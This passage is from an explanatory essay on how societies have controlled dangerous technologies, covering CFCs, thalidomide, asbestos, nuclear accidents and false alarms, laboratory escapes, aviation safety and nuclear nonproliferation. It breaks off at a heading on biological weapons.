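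Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, don't destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes how countries extended the treaty in 2016 to cut HFCs. World HFC production peaked in 2023. Governments could correct the problem more easily this time because they knew the harm, had a working treaty and had substitutes for many uses.

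The success also involved luck, because industry had used chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that he thought using bromine would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it.

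### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. It seemed safe because even large overdoses rarely killed anyone. Pregnant women in dozens of countries took it for sleeplessness and morning sickness. More than 10,000 of their children were born with severe defects, most famously shortened or missing limbs, and many died soon after birth.

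Thalidomide injured babies whose mothers took it in early pregnancy, and the injuries were obvious at birth, about eight months later. Doctors still took four years to find the cause, because each saw only a few cases and nobody was counting birth defects across West Germany. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg who had been questioning parents, called the manufacturer, Grünenthal, to say that he suspected the drug. The company resisted, but a newspaper published his suspicion, and Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in West Germany less than two weeks after his call. The surge in birth defects there ended the following summer.

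Collingridge's second premise hardly applies to thalidomide. The drug was very popular, but doctors had other sedatives, and nobody had to rebuild anything to stop using it. Some countries were slower to withdraw it, and the survivors have lived with their injuries ever since.

The doctors who prescribed the drug did not suspect that it could harm unborn children, but by 1960 some patients who took it for a long time had developed nerve damage. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), noticed a report of this and kept asking the American distributor for more evidence. She never approved the drug, so the United States had few cases of birth defects, mostly from samples that the distributor had given to doctors.

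Until October 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within a fixed period. A law passed that month required the FDA to approve a drug before it was sold, and required companies to show through controlled studies that it was effective as well as safe. Other countries also introduced or tightened safety checks. These laws weaken the dilemma's first premise by making companies find out more before millions of people take a drug, but they can't remove it. By the 3/n rule, a trial in which none of 3,000 people suffers a given injury shows only that the injury affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000, and a one-year trial can't show a drug's effects after twenty years.

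### Asbestos

Warnings about asbestos came before its use was entrenched. Asbestos is a group of minerals made of fine fibers that don't burn. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. At the time, the world mined only about 30,000 tonnes a year.

A British government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers it examined. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only certain factory jobs. In the United States, the president of one asbestos manufacturer wrote to a lawyer at another in 1935 that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

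Some of the danger of asbestos was unknown at first. The epidemiologist Richard Doll established the link with lung cancer in 1955. In 1960 doctors in South Africa connected asbestos with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, including in people who had only lived near the mines. The early warnings that went unheeded were about factory workers. By the time the danger to everybody else became known, builders were putting asbestos into roofs, pipes, ships and schools.

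World asbestos production peaked in the late 1970s at nearly 5 million tonnes a year, up from 30,000 tonnes in 1900, which means it doubled about every ten and a half years. Mesothelioma often appears about forty years after exposure. At that growth rate, only about 7% (2^(−40/10.5)) of the asbestos produced by the peak was at least forty years old. This is only a rough guide to deaths, because production doesn't measure how much asbestos people inhaled. Still, at the peak, most of the deaths from asbestos already in use were yet to come.

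Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's report, and about 2,500 people there still died of mesothelioma each year in the 2010s. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the agency did not ban the main remaining type until 2024. The world still mines more than a million tonnes a year, much of it for cheap roofing. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year.

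### Parson on how the dilemma works in practice

In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines how the dilemma has worked out since Collingridge described it. He thinks that the tension is real but that experience refutes the claim that control is impossible. For each risk, he asks separately how well people understand it and whether they have the legal, political and technical means to act. Good understanding can make up for limited means, and strong means can make up for poor understanding.

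In his view, people have usually managed three types of risk fairly well:

- *New technologies that do harm in familiar ways.* Someone who knows what soot does to lungs can judge a new engine by its exhaust, without waiting for people to fall ill.
- *Complex systems with precaution built in*, such as airliners and nuclear power stations. Nobody can calculate every accident, but a limited number of competent organizations run these systems with several layers of protection, and hardly anyone argues against strict safety.
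- *Extreme risks from scientific experiments*, such as early gene splicing. The risks are very hard to estimate, but funders can stop the work. Parson admits that the good outcomes might have been luck.

People have had more trouble when scientists discover a new way something causes harm, as with CFCs, or when the harm depends on how people respond, as with smartphones. Parson also lists loosely defined fields, such as artificial intelligence, where one name covers many different activities. Rules for such a field can easily cover harmless work and miss dangerous work.

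Parson expects a newly discovered cause of harm to be a better predictor of difficulty and delay than a new technology. The three cases give this only limited support. The way CFCs destroy ozone was new to science, yet governments had a treaty within 13 years. Asbestos use grew for most of a century, even though inspectors had known for decades that dust damages lungs. Parson does say that supporters of regulation often lose at first even when the science is familiar, and that they tend to win later. But a late win is a success only if the damage in the meantime is bearable, and with asbestos it was enormous.

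Parson suggests several ways around the dilemma. Experts who assess risks could take disciplined speculation more seriously, for example by asking how people might want to use a new capability. Governments could impose controls earlier, including on research, before they know exactly which are best. Some of these controls would be wrong, so they should be easy to tighten or relax, and technical agencies should have more authority to adjust them. This applies Collingridge's remedy to the rules as well as to the technology. The Montreal Protocol worked in much this way, with regular scientific reviews and a first target that governments soon tightened. Parson acknowledges that his approach would move some power from elected politicians to experts.

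### Why some late corrections succeeded

| | CFCs | Thalidomide | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Ready for sprays; others followed within years | Other sedatives | Available for most uses by the time of the bans |
| Who had to act | A few chemical companies and their governments | One company and its licensees | Many mines, manufacturers and builders |
| Visibility of the harm | Low until the ozone hole of 1985 | High, once somebody compared cases | Low; illness decades later |
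| After use stops | Recovery over several decades | New cases end within nine months | Deaths continue for decades, and old buildings still contain it |
| From warning to effective action | 13 years | Under two weeks in West Germany | About a century in Britain |

Substitutes seem to have been necessary but not sufficient, since asbestos had them too. Visible harm mattered a great deal. Countries agreed to limit CFCs within two years of the ozone hole's discovery, after eleven years in which the theory alone had not persuaded them to. Whether the damage stops when use stops affects how much good it does to act more than how easy it is to act. Britain's asbestos ban was as complete as West Germany's withdrawal of thalidomide, but it came too late for people who had already breathed in the fibers.

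A dangerous product can be easier or harder to control when only a few companies make it. A small group of companies produced leaded petrol and used their position to dominate the research on it for forty years. DuPont also resisted limits on CFCs for more than a decade, but it could expect to sell the replacements.

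## Keeping a known danger in check for decades

West Germany ended the harm from thalidomide by withdrawing the drug. But people want to keep flying, running nuclear reactors and studying viruses, and several governments want to keep nuclear weapons. Somebody has to manage the danger of these technologies every day for as long as they are in use. Sociologists disagree about whether any organization can do this indefinitely.

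### Normal accidents and Three Mile Island

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argues that serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in systems that combine two properties.

The first property is *complex interactions*, which means that parts affect each other in ways the operators neither expect nor see. A plant with 100 components has 4,950 pairs that could fail together and 161,700 groups of three, far too many to test.

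The other property is *tight coupling*, which means that a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, with little chance to stop and think. A review of *Normal Accidents* by AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research, notes that many health-care organizations are complex but only hospitals would count as tightly coupled.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post office | Dam |
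| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power station |

A university is complicated, but if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class next week. A fault in a dam can't wait like that, but engineers can easily see what will happen if the dam cracks. Of these three, only a nuclear power station is both complicated and intolerant of delay. By "normal", Perrow means that the accidents come from the nature of the system, and they may still be rare.

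His main example is Three Mile Island. At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag covered one of the warning lights. A relief valve opened to reduce the rising pressure, and the control rods stopped the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel was still producing heat.

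The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. A light on the control panel went off, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. They also had no gauge for the water around the fuel, so they relied on the level in a tank connected to the reactor. Because that level was rising, they thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before somebody closed another valve and stopped the leak. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity, and studies have found little or no effect on the health of people nearby.

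Perrow also argues that extra safeguards can cause accidents by making a system more complex. The Chernobyl explosion, for example, followed a test of a safety measure.

The accident at Three Mile Island was less surprising than this account suggests. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos warning that this could happen again, but the company did not pass the warning on to other plants. The failure to act on this warning was therefore the most important part of the accident, which a letter might have prevented. Perrow explains convincingly why operators get confused,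 but his argument that the confusion has to end in disaster is less convincing.

### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They called these *high-reliability organizations*.

One organization the researchers studied was the aircraft carrier, where jets land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Many of the crew are around twenty years old, and a large share leave every year. The researchers found that the crew trained constantly, checked each other's work and kept talking over several channels at once. Anyone on deck, however junior, could stop a landing. In one often-repeated case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in.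 The crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

Air traffic controllers also followed the usual chain of command when traffic was light. When it got heavy, colleagues gathered behind the busiest controller to watch for mistakes, and supervisors offered advice instead of giving orders. These organizations combined central control with independent action by operators by switching between them. Perrow had argued that no organization can do both, though tight coupling requires central control and complex interactions require operators to act independently.

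The Berkeley studies are good evidence that habits matter, but the researchers chose organizations that already had good records, so they may have left out others with the same habits and worse luck. Carrier crews also practice thousands of landings a year, and nobody can practice core melts that way. Perrow thought air traffic control had become safer because better organization and technology had made it simpler and more loosely coupled, which would fit his theory.

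### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* tests the two theories against each other on American nuclear weapons. Sagan expected this to be a hard case for Perrow's theory because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and a strong reason to be careful, and had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident.

Sagan found many near misses. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

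A safeguard at Thule, in Greenland, supports Perrow's point about added complexity. The United States had a radar there to detect Soviet missiles. The air force kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby so that, if contact with the radar broke off, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed the base. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had crashed into the radar, the United States would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, just as it would have in an attack.

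Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He also found that the military learned slowly, because officers had reasons to hide mistakes or blame them on one person. The other side could reply that no accident had led to a nuclear explosion or a war, which is what high reliability would look like. Looking at what stopped each accident from going further helps to judge between the two views.

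### The bombs at Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reproduces a report by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' safety devices. Both bombs were set to "safe", but the plane's breakup triggered several steps that normally required a crew.

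- *Weapon 1.* The forces of the breakup pulled out the safety pins, and the bomb began its arming sequence. Its parachute opened, and it landed almost intact. The switch between "safe" and "armed" stayed at "safe" and prevented an explosion.
- *Weapon 2.* The parachute did not open, so a timer never started and the high-voltage battery stayed off. When the bomb hit the ground, the shock turned the same kind of switch to "armed". It also broke the switch's electrical contacts, which would have had to be intact for the bomb to go off.

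The switch in Weapon 1 worked, but the accident showed that a crash could turn a switch of that type the wrong way, and similar switches had failed in other incidents. In August 1958 a briefing officer had told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

In the late 1960s safety officials decided that the yearly risk of an accidental detonation across the whole arsenal, which held ten thousand or more weapons, should be no greater than one in a million. This put a number on adequate control in the strict sense, but nobody could show that the arsenal met it. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that for some kinds of accident they could not even work out how unsafe a given weapon was. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements would do, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Experts at Sandia were rightly disturbed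 by this. By the 3/n rule, eighty years without an accidental explosion show only that the yearly chance is below about 1 in 27.

### False alarms and a stray missile

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile launch. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software for simulating an attack had somehow fed its data into the live warning display. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

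The United States had radars and satellites that could check the warning. Neither showed an attack, and the military canceled the alert, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers doubted the warning from the start because tension with the Soviet Union was low.

On June 3, 1980, a NORAD computer sent messages reporting 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. The messages normally reported "000" missiles, but a faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD kept the computer running to find the fault, and three days later it produced the same false alarm. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that some crews started their engines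 again.

In the best-known story about these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 incoming missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. The aide's notes, published in 2020, leave it unclear whether the call happened at all.

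Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that a malfunction might cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The Soviet Union depended on such a safeguard on September 26, 1983. Tension was much higher than in 1979, since Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as a launch.

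On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. The missile landed about 125 kilometers inside the country, damaged a wall and hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*. Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* reports that Pakistan did not fire back.

India first blamed a technical malfunction for the accidental firing of a BrahMos missile towards Pakistan, then dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* reports that the air force told a court in 2024 that connectors which allowed the missile to fire had been left plugged in. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports that one of the dismissed officers disputes the air force's account.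 A government lawyer in the same case, quoted by The Wire, said the accident could have led to war.

### Whether safeguards held or luck did

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Optimists treat near misses as proof that safeguards work and pessimists as proof of luck, and a simple calculation shows how both can be partly right.

Suppose a weapon has four independent safeguards, and in a crash each fails one time in ten. All four will fail in 1 crash out of 10,000. Exactly three will fail in:

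4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0036

That is 36 crashes out of 10,000. Even if the safeguards work as intended, there should be 36 alarming near misses for every disaster, so a few near misses don't prove that a system is badly designed.

They do become worrying as they add up. If q is the chance that the last safeguard fails, the chance of surviving m such events is:

(1 − q)ᵐ

If the last safeguard has a one in ten chance of failing at each near miss, the chance of getting through ten near misses is only 35%, compared with 99% if the chance of failure is one in a thousand. The number of near misses therefore matters less than how reliable the last safeguard was, which nobody can learn from a single success.

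It also matters whether that safeguard was deliberate. The switch in Weapon 1 and the radar checks in 1979 worked as intended, while the broken contacts in Weapon 2 and the low tension in 1979 were luck. Petrov's case falls in between, since the Soviet military wanted an officer to assess the warning, but another officer might have assessed it differently. On this evidence, the safeguards on nuclear weapons prevented a lot but left more to luck than the officials in charge admitted.

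### Escapes from laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have to keep them inside, and they have failed at this repeatedly.

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza that had not circulated for twenty years spread from China and the Soviet Union around the world. Flu viruses normally change every year, but this one was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, so it had probably been stored in a freezer. Many scientists suspected a laboratory accident. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial was more likely, perhaps one using a live virus that had not been weakened enough. The American virologist Peter Palese wrote that a Chinese colleague had attributed the outbreak to vaccine trials involving several thousand military recruits. The exact cause is still unsettled, but people almost certainly started the pandemic.

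In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox. She died a month later, almost a year after the last natural case, and is the last person known to have died of the disease. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Inspectors from the World Health Organization had criticized the laboratory's safety that May, and it was due to close at the end of the year. Official investigators thought the virus had traveled through an air duct, but a court later found this unproven, and nobody knows how it reached her.

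The first SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Within ten months the virus had escaped from laboratories in three places:

| Date | Place | People exposed | People infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | Singapore | 84 | 1 |
| December 2003 | Taiwan | 74 | 1 |
| April 2004 | Beijing | 747 | 11 |

These figures come from *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, a survey by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) in *Lancet Microbe*. The survey attributes all three escapes to errors in procedure. In Beijing, the infected included a researcher's mother, who died. Quarantine stopped each outbreak. The outbreaks were easier to stop because people with SARS are most infectious when they are already obviously ill.

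Blacksell and colleagues found reports worldwide of 16 pathogen escapes and 309 infections, eight of them fatal, among laboratory workers and students. Errors in procedure caused 69% of the infections. The eight deaths don't include the mother in Beijing, who neither worked nor studied in a laboratory. The largest escape was in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, when a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually comes from livestock.

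The true numbers are almost certainly higher. The survey found 238 infections in the United States and only 11 in China, which probably reflects how thoroughly each country reports them. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and the Soviet government lied for years about an anthrax leak in 1979. As a result, a laboratory in one country may never hear about a mistake in another. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extends the period to 2024 and finds 712 infections. Nobody counts how many experiments laboratories do, so neither review can give an infection rate, and nobody can say whether laboratories are getting safer.

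### Commercial aviation

Airlines count nearly every flight, and their record is the best evidence that people can make a dangerous technology steadily safer. In 1959, early in the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit group. Ten years later, they had fewer than five.

The fatal accident figure for 2025 varies by source. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 0.21 per million. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, covers only scheduled flights and reports four, or 0.11 per million. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers only larger jets and reports three, or 0.09 per million.

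Airbus leaves out the year's worst crash, in which 260 people died when an Air India Boeing 787 went down in June, because investigators have not yet classified its cause. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) omits it for the same reason. Including it would hardly change the long-term trend, since Boeing counts 31 other fatal accidents in the past ten years. Even using IATA's figure, the rate is more than 150 times lower than in 1959.

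Better machines explain part of this. In the 1980s airliners got screens that showed pilots their position and systems that warned them of high ground ahead. Airbus finds that planes of this generation flew into the ground under full control 87% less often than older ones. Newer designs, whose computers stop pilots from flying too slowly or too steeply, lose control in flight 91% less often than the generation before them. Airbus makes most of the newest planes, so it has an interest in the comparison, and airlines that can afford new planes may also train their pilots better. But the evidence is still fairly convincing, because the accidents that declined are the ones the new equipment was meant to prevent.

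The rest of the explanation lies in how the industry learns.

*Investigation.* Under international rules, the country where an aviation accident occurs must investigate it and report the findings. The purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The investigation of the Comet airliner, in which engineers tested a cabin in a water tank until it burst, was an early model. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023.

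*Shared reporting.* In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain because its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA runs it because pilots might not trust the agency that can take away their licenses. Pilots who report an honest mistake within ten days usually escape a penalty.

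*Certification.* A manufacturer has to convince a regulator that a design is safe before airlines can fly passengers in it. Regulators also license pilots and mechanics, and can ground a whole type of aircraft.

Aviation can learn from many small failures. Most of the 51 accidents that IATA counted in 2025 killed nobody. The most common types included planes scraping their tails on the runway and trouble with landing gear. Accidents like these give the industry a chance to find faults without anyone dying. Even a fatal crash kills at most several hundred people, and the industry survives to fix the cause.

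These methods work better in some countries than others. In MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra put the risk of death at 1 in 13.7 million per passenger boarding in 2018–2022, down from 1 in 350,000 fifty years earlier. But the risk was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the weakest records as in the safest. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so maintenance, training and oversight probably explain much of the gap.

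The Boeing 737 MAX shows that safety can lapse even in this industry. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when the plane seemed to be climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a flight from Jakarta. The pilots fought it until the plane crashed, killing 189 people.

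The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Less than five months later, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators grounded the MAX only after that crash, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. The first crash had given them most of what they needed to prevent the second, so the second crash reflected a failure to use the industry's own method. Boeing's figures show no fatal MAX crashes between its return to service and the end of 2025.

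### Reactor operators who inspect one another

American nuclear power companies adopted some of aviation's methods after Three Mile Island. The warning from Davis-Besse had never reached the operators who needed it, and the companies realized that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees later called the companies "hostages of each other". Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), says the same of today's AI companies and recommends that they follow the nuclear industry's approach.

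INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. They watch people work, look for bad habits as well as broken rules, and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but its president announces them at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant got a poor grade has to face competitors who know about it. The industry's insurer also charges more for badly graded plants. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends warnings to all the companies.

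Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a harsh report on its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked partly because the regulator could close plants.

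Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a rough sign of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. INPO wasn't the only reason, because the government also tightened its rules after the 1979 accident and operators gained experience. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining about a centimeter thick still held back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years, through INPO's visits and the government's inspections.

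## Preventing the spread and use of dangerous inventions

American reactor operators put up with inspections partly because a government agency could close their plants, but no agency has that power over governments. When a state wants a dangerous weapon, other states can bargain with it, threaten it or attack it, but they usually need its consent to inspect its laboratories.

Controlling the possession and use of a dangerous technology therefore depends largely on *restraint*, a decision not to develop or use it despite an incentive to do so. Governments also need a way to tell whether others are showing restraint.

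### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson how to keep other countries from building atomic bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of its report, thought secrecy wouldn't work because other countries could learn the physics. But they couldn't make a bomb without uranium, and people then believed that only a few mines had enough good ore. The report proposed an international authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine, run the plants that could make material for bombs, and license peaceful uses. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess at a government's intentions.

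Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, made it stricter. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto, and the United States would start destroying its own bombs only after the plan was in operation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and introducing controls afterwards.

Each proposal left one side exposed. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Soviet Union abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on December 31, 1946, and within weeks the plan had failed.

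*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the original, gentler plan, which suggests that Baruch's changes caused it to fail. But the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted no outside control at all. The original plan would probably have failed too. It also depended on uranium being rare, and by the 1950s prospectors had found too much of it for anyone to own it all.

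The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear material but doesn't own it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one explanation, that this treaty did better because by the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from gaining the same ability.

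### Kennedy's forecast

Five years before that treaty, the American president gave the best-known forecast of how far nuclear weapons would spread. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might soon be many more nuclear powers:

| Year | Kennedy's figure | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |

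The last column counts Israel from about 1967, although it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and India from its first test in 1974. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Knox and Squassoni (2021) point out that the US Defense Department had predicted a total of twelve earlier the same year, which was much closer. Kennedy also qualified his forecast with "unless we are successful", meaning successful in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Governments agreed on a partial ban that summer. The low number today could mean that Kennedy was too gloomy or that the policies worked, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

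Countries that started toward nuclear weapons and then stopped are better evidence. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. A stricter count includes only about 17 dedicated projects, ten of which produced a weapon. So between a quarter and three fifths of the attempts succeeded, depending on what counts as an attempt. South Africa, one of the ten successes, built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

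Governments gave up their pursuit of nuclear weapons for different reasons. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop in the 1970s, and both depended on it for protection. Sweden had the skills and the uranium but decided it would be safer without a bomb. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks political pressure has mattered more than law, and that the difficulty of building a bomb gave the pressure time to work. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and hard to hide. If people could start a nuclear chain reaction with household ingredients, as Sandberg asks readers to imagine, treaties would have done little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

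Civilian nuclear power programs have rarely led to bombs (*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*), although people long expected them to because they use many of the same plants as weapons programs. About thirty countries have nuclear power stations, and most of them have no bomb, while Israel and North Korea have bombs and no commercial nuclear power.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In October 2026, Iran was at war with the United States and was considering whether to leave, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026).

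### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. The usual explanation is *deterrence*, meaning each side expects the other to hit back. This fits the United States and the Soviet Union, but it doesn't explain why nuclear powers held back against enemies who had no bomb. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union accepted it in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. Britain, also a nuclear power, used only conventional weapons to fight for the Falkland Islands after Argentina seized them in 1982.

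Something else must have contributed. Leaders may have felt revulsion at using nuclear weapons, feared setting a precedent, worried about what the enemy's allies would do, or seen no target worth the trouble. Each of these motives favored restraint, so historians can't measure their effects separately. Luck also played a part, since false alarms brought the Cold War powers closer to nuclear war than either intended. As with accidental explosions, a record of eighty-one years is too short to show that the yearly chance of nuclear war is tiny.

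### Nuclear limits in late 2026

Governments have been better at limiting the number of nuclear-armed states than the number of weapons. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, says the number of warheads peaked at 70,000 in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, a fall of 83%.

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. China's arsenal grew from around 600 warheads to about 620, and Kristensen and Korda expect it to keep growing.

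New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had offered to respect the limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied, and that Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the Americans did. The treaty had also required both sides to declare their forces, so outsiders now know less about them.

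On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals. A separate treaty bans nuclear weapons, and Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) counts 101 countries that have joined or are joining, none of which has nuclear weapons.

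### Biological weapons, a ban without inspectors

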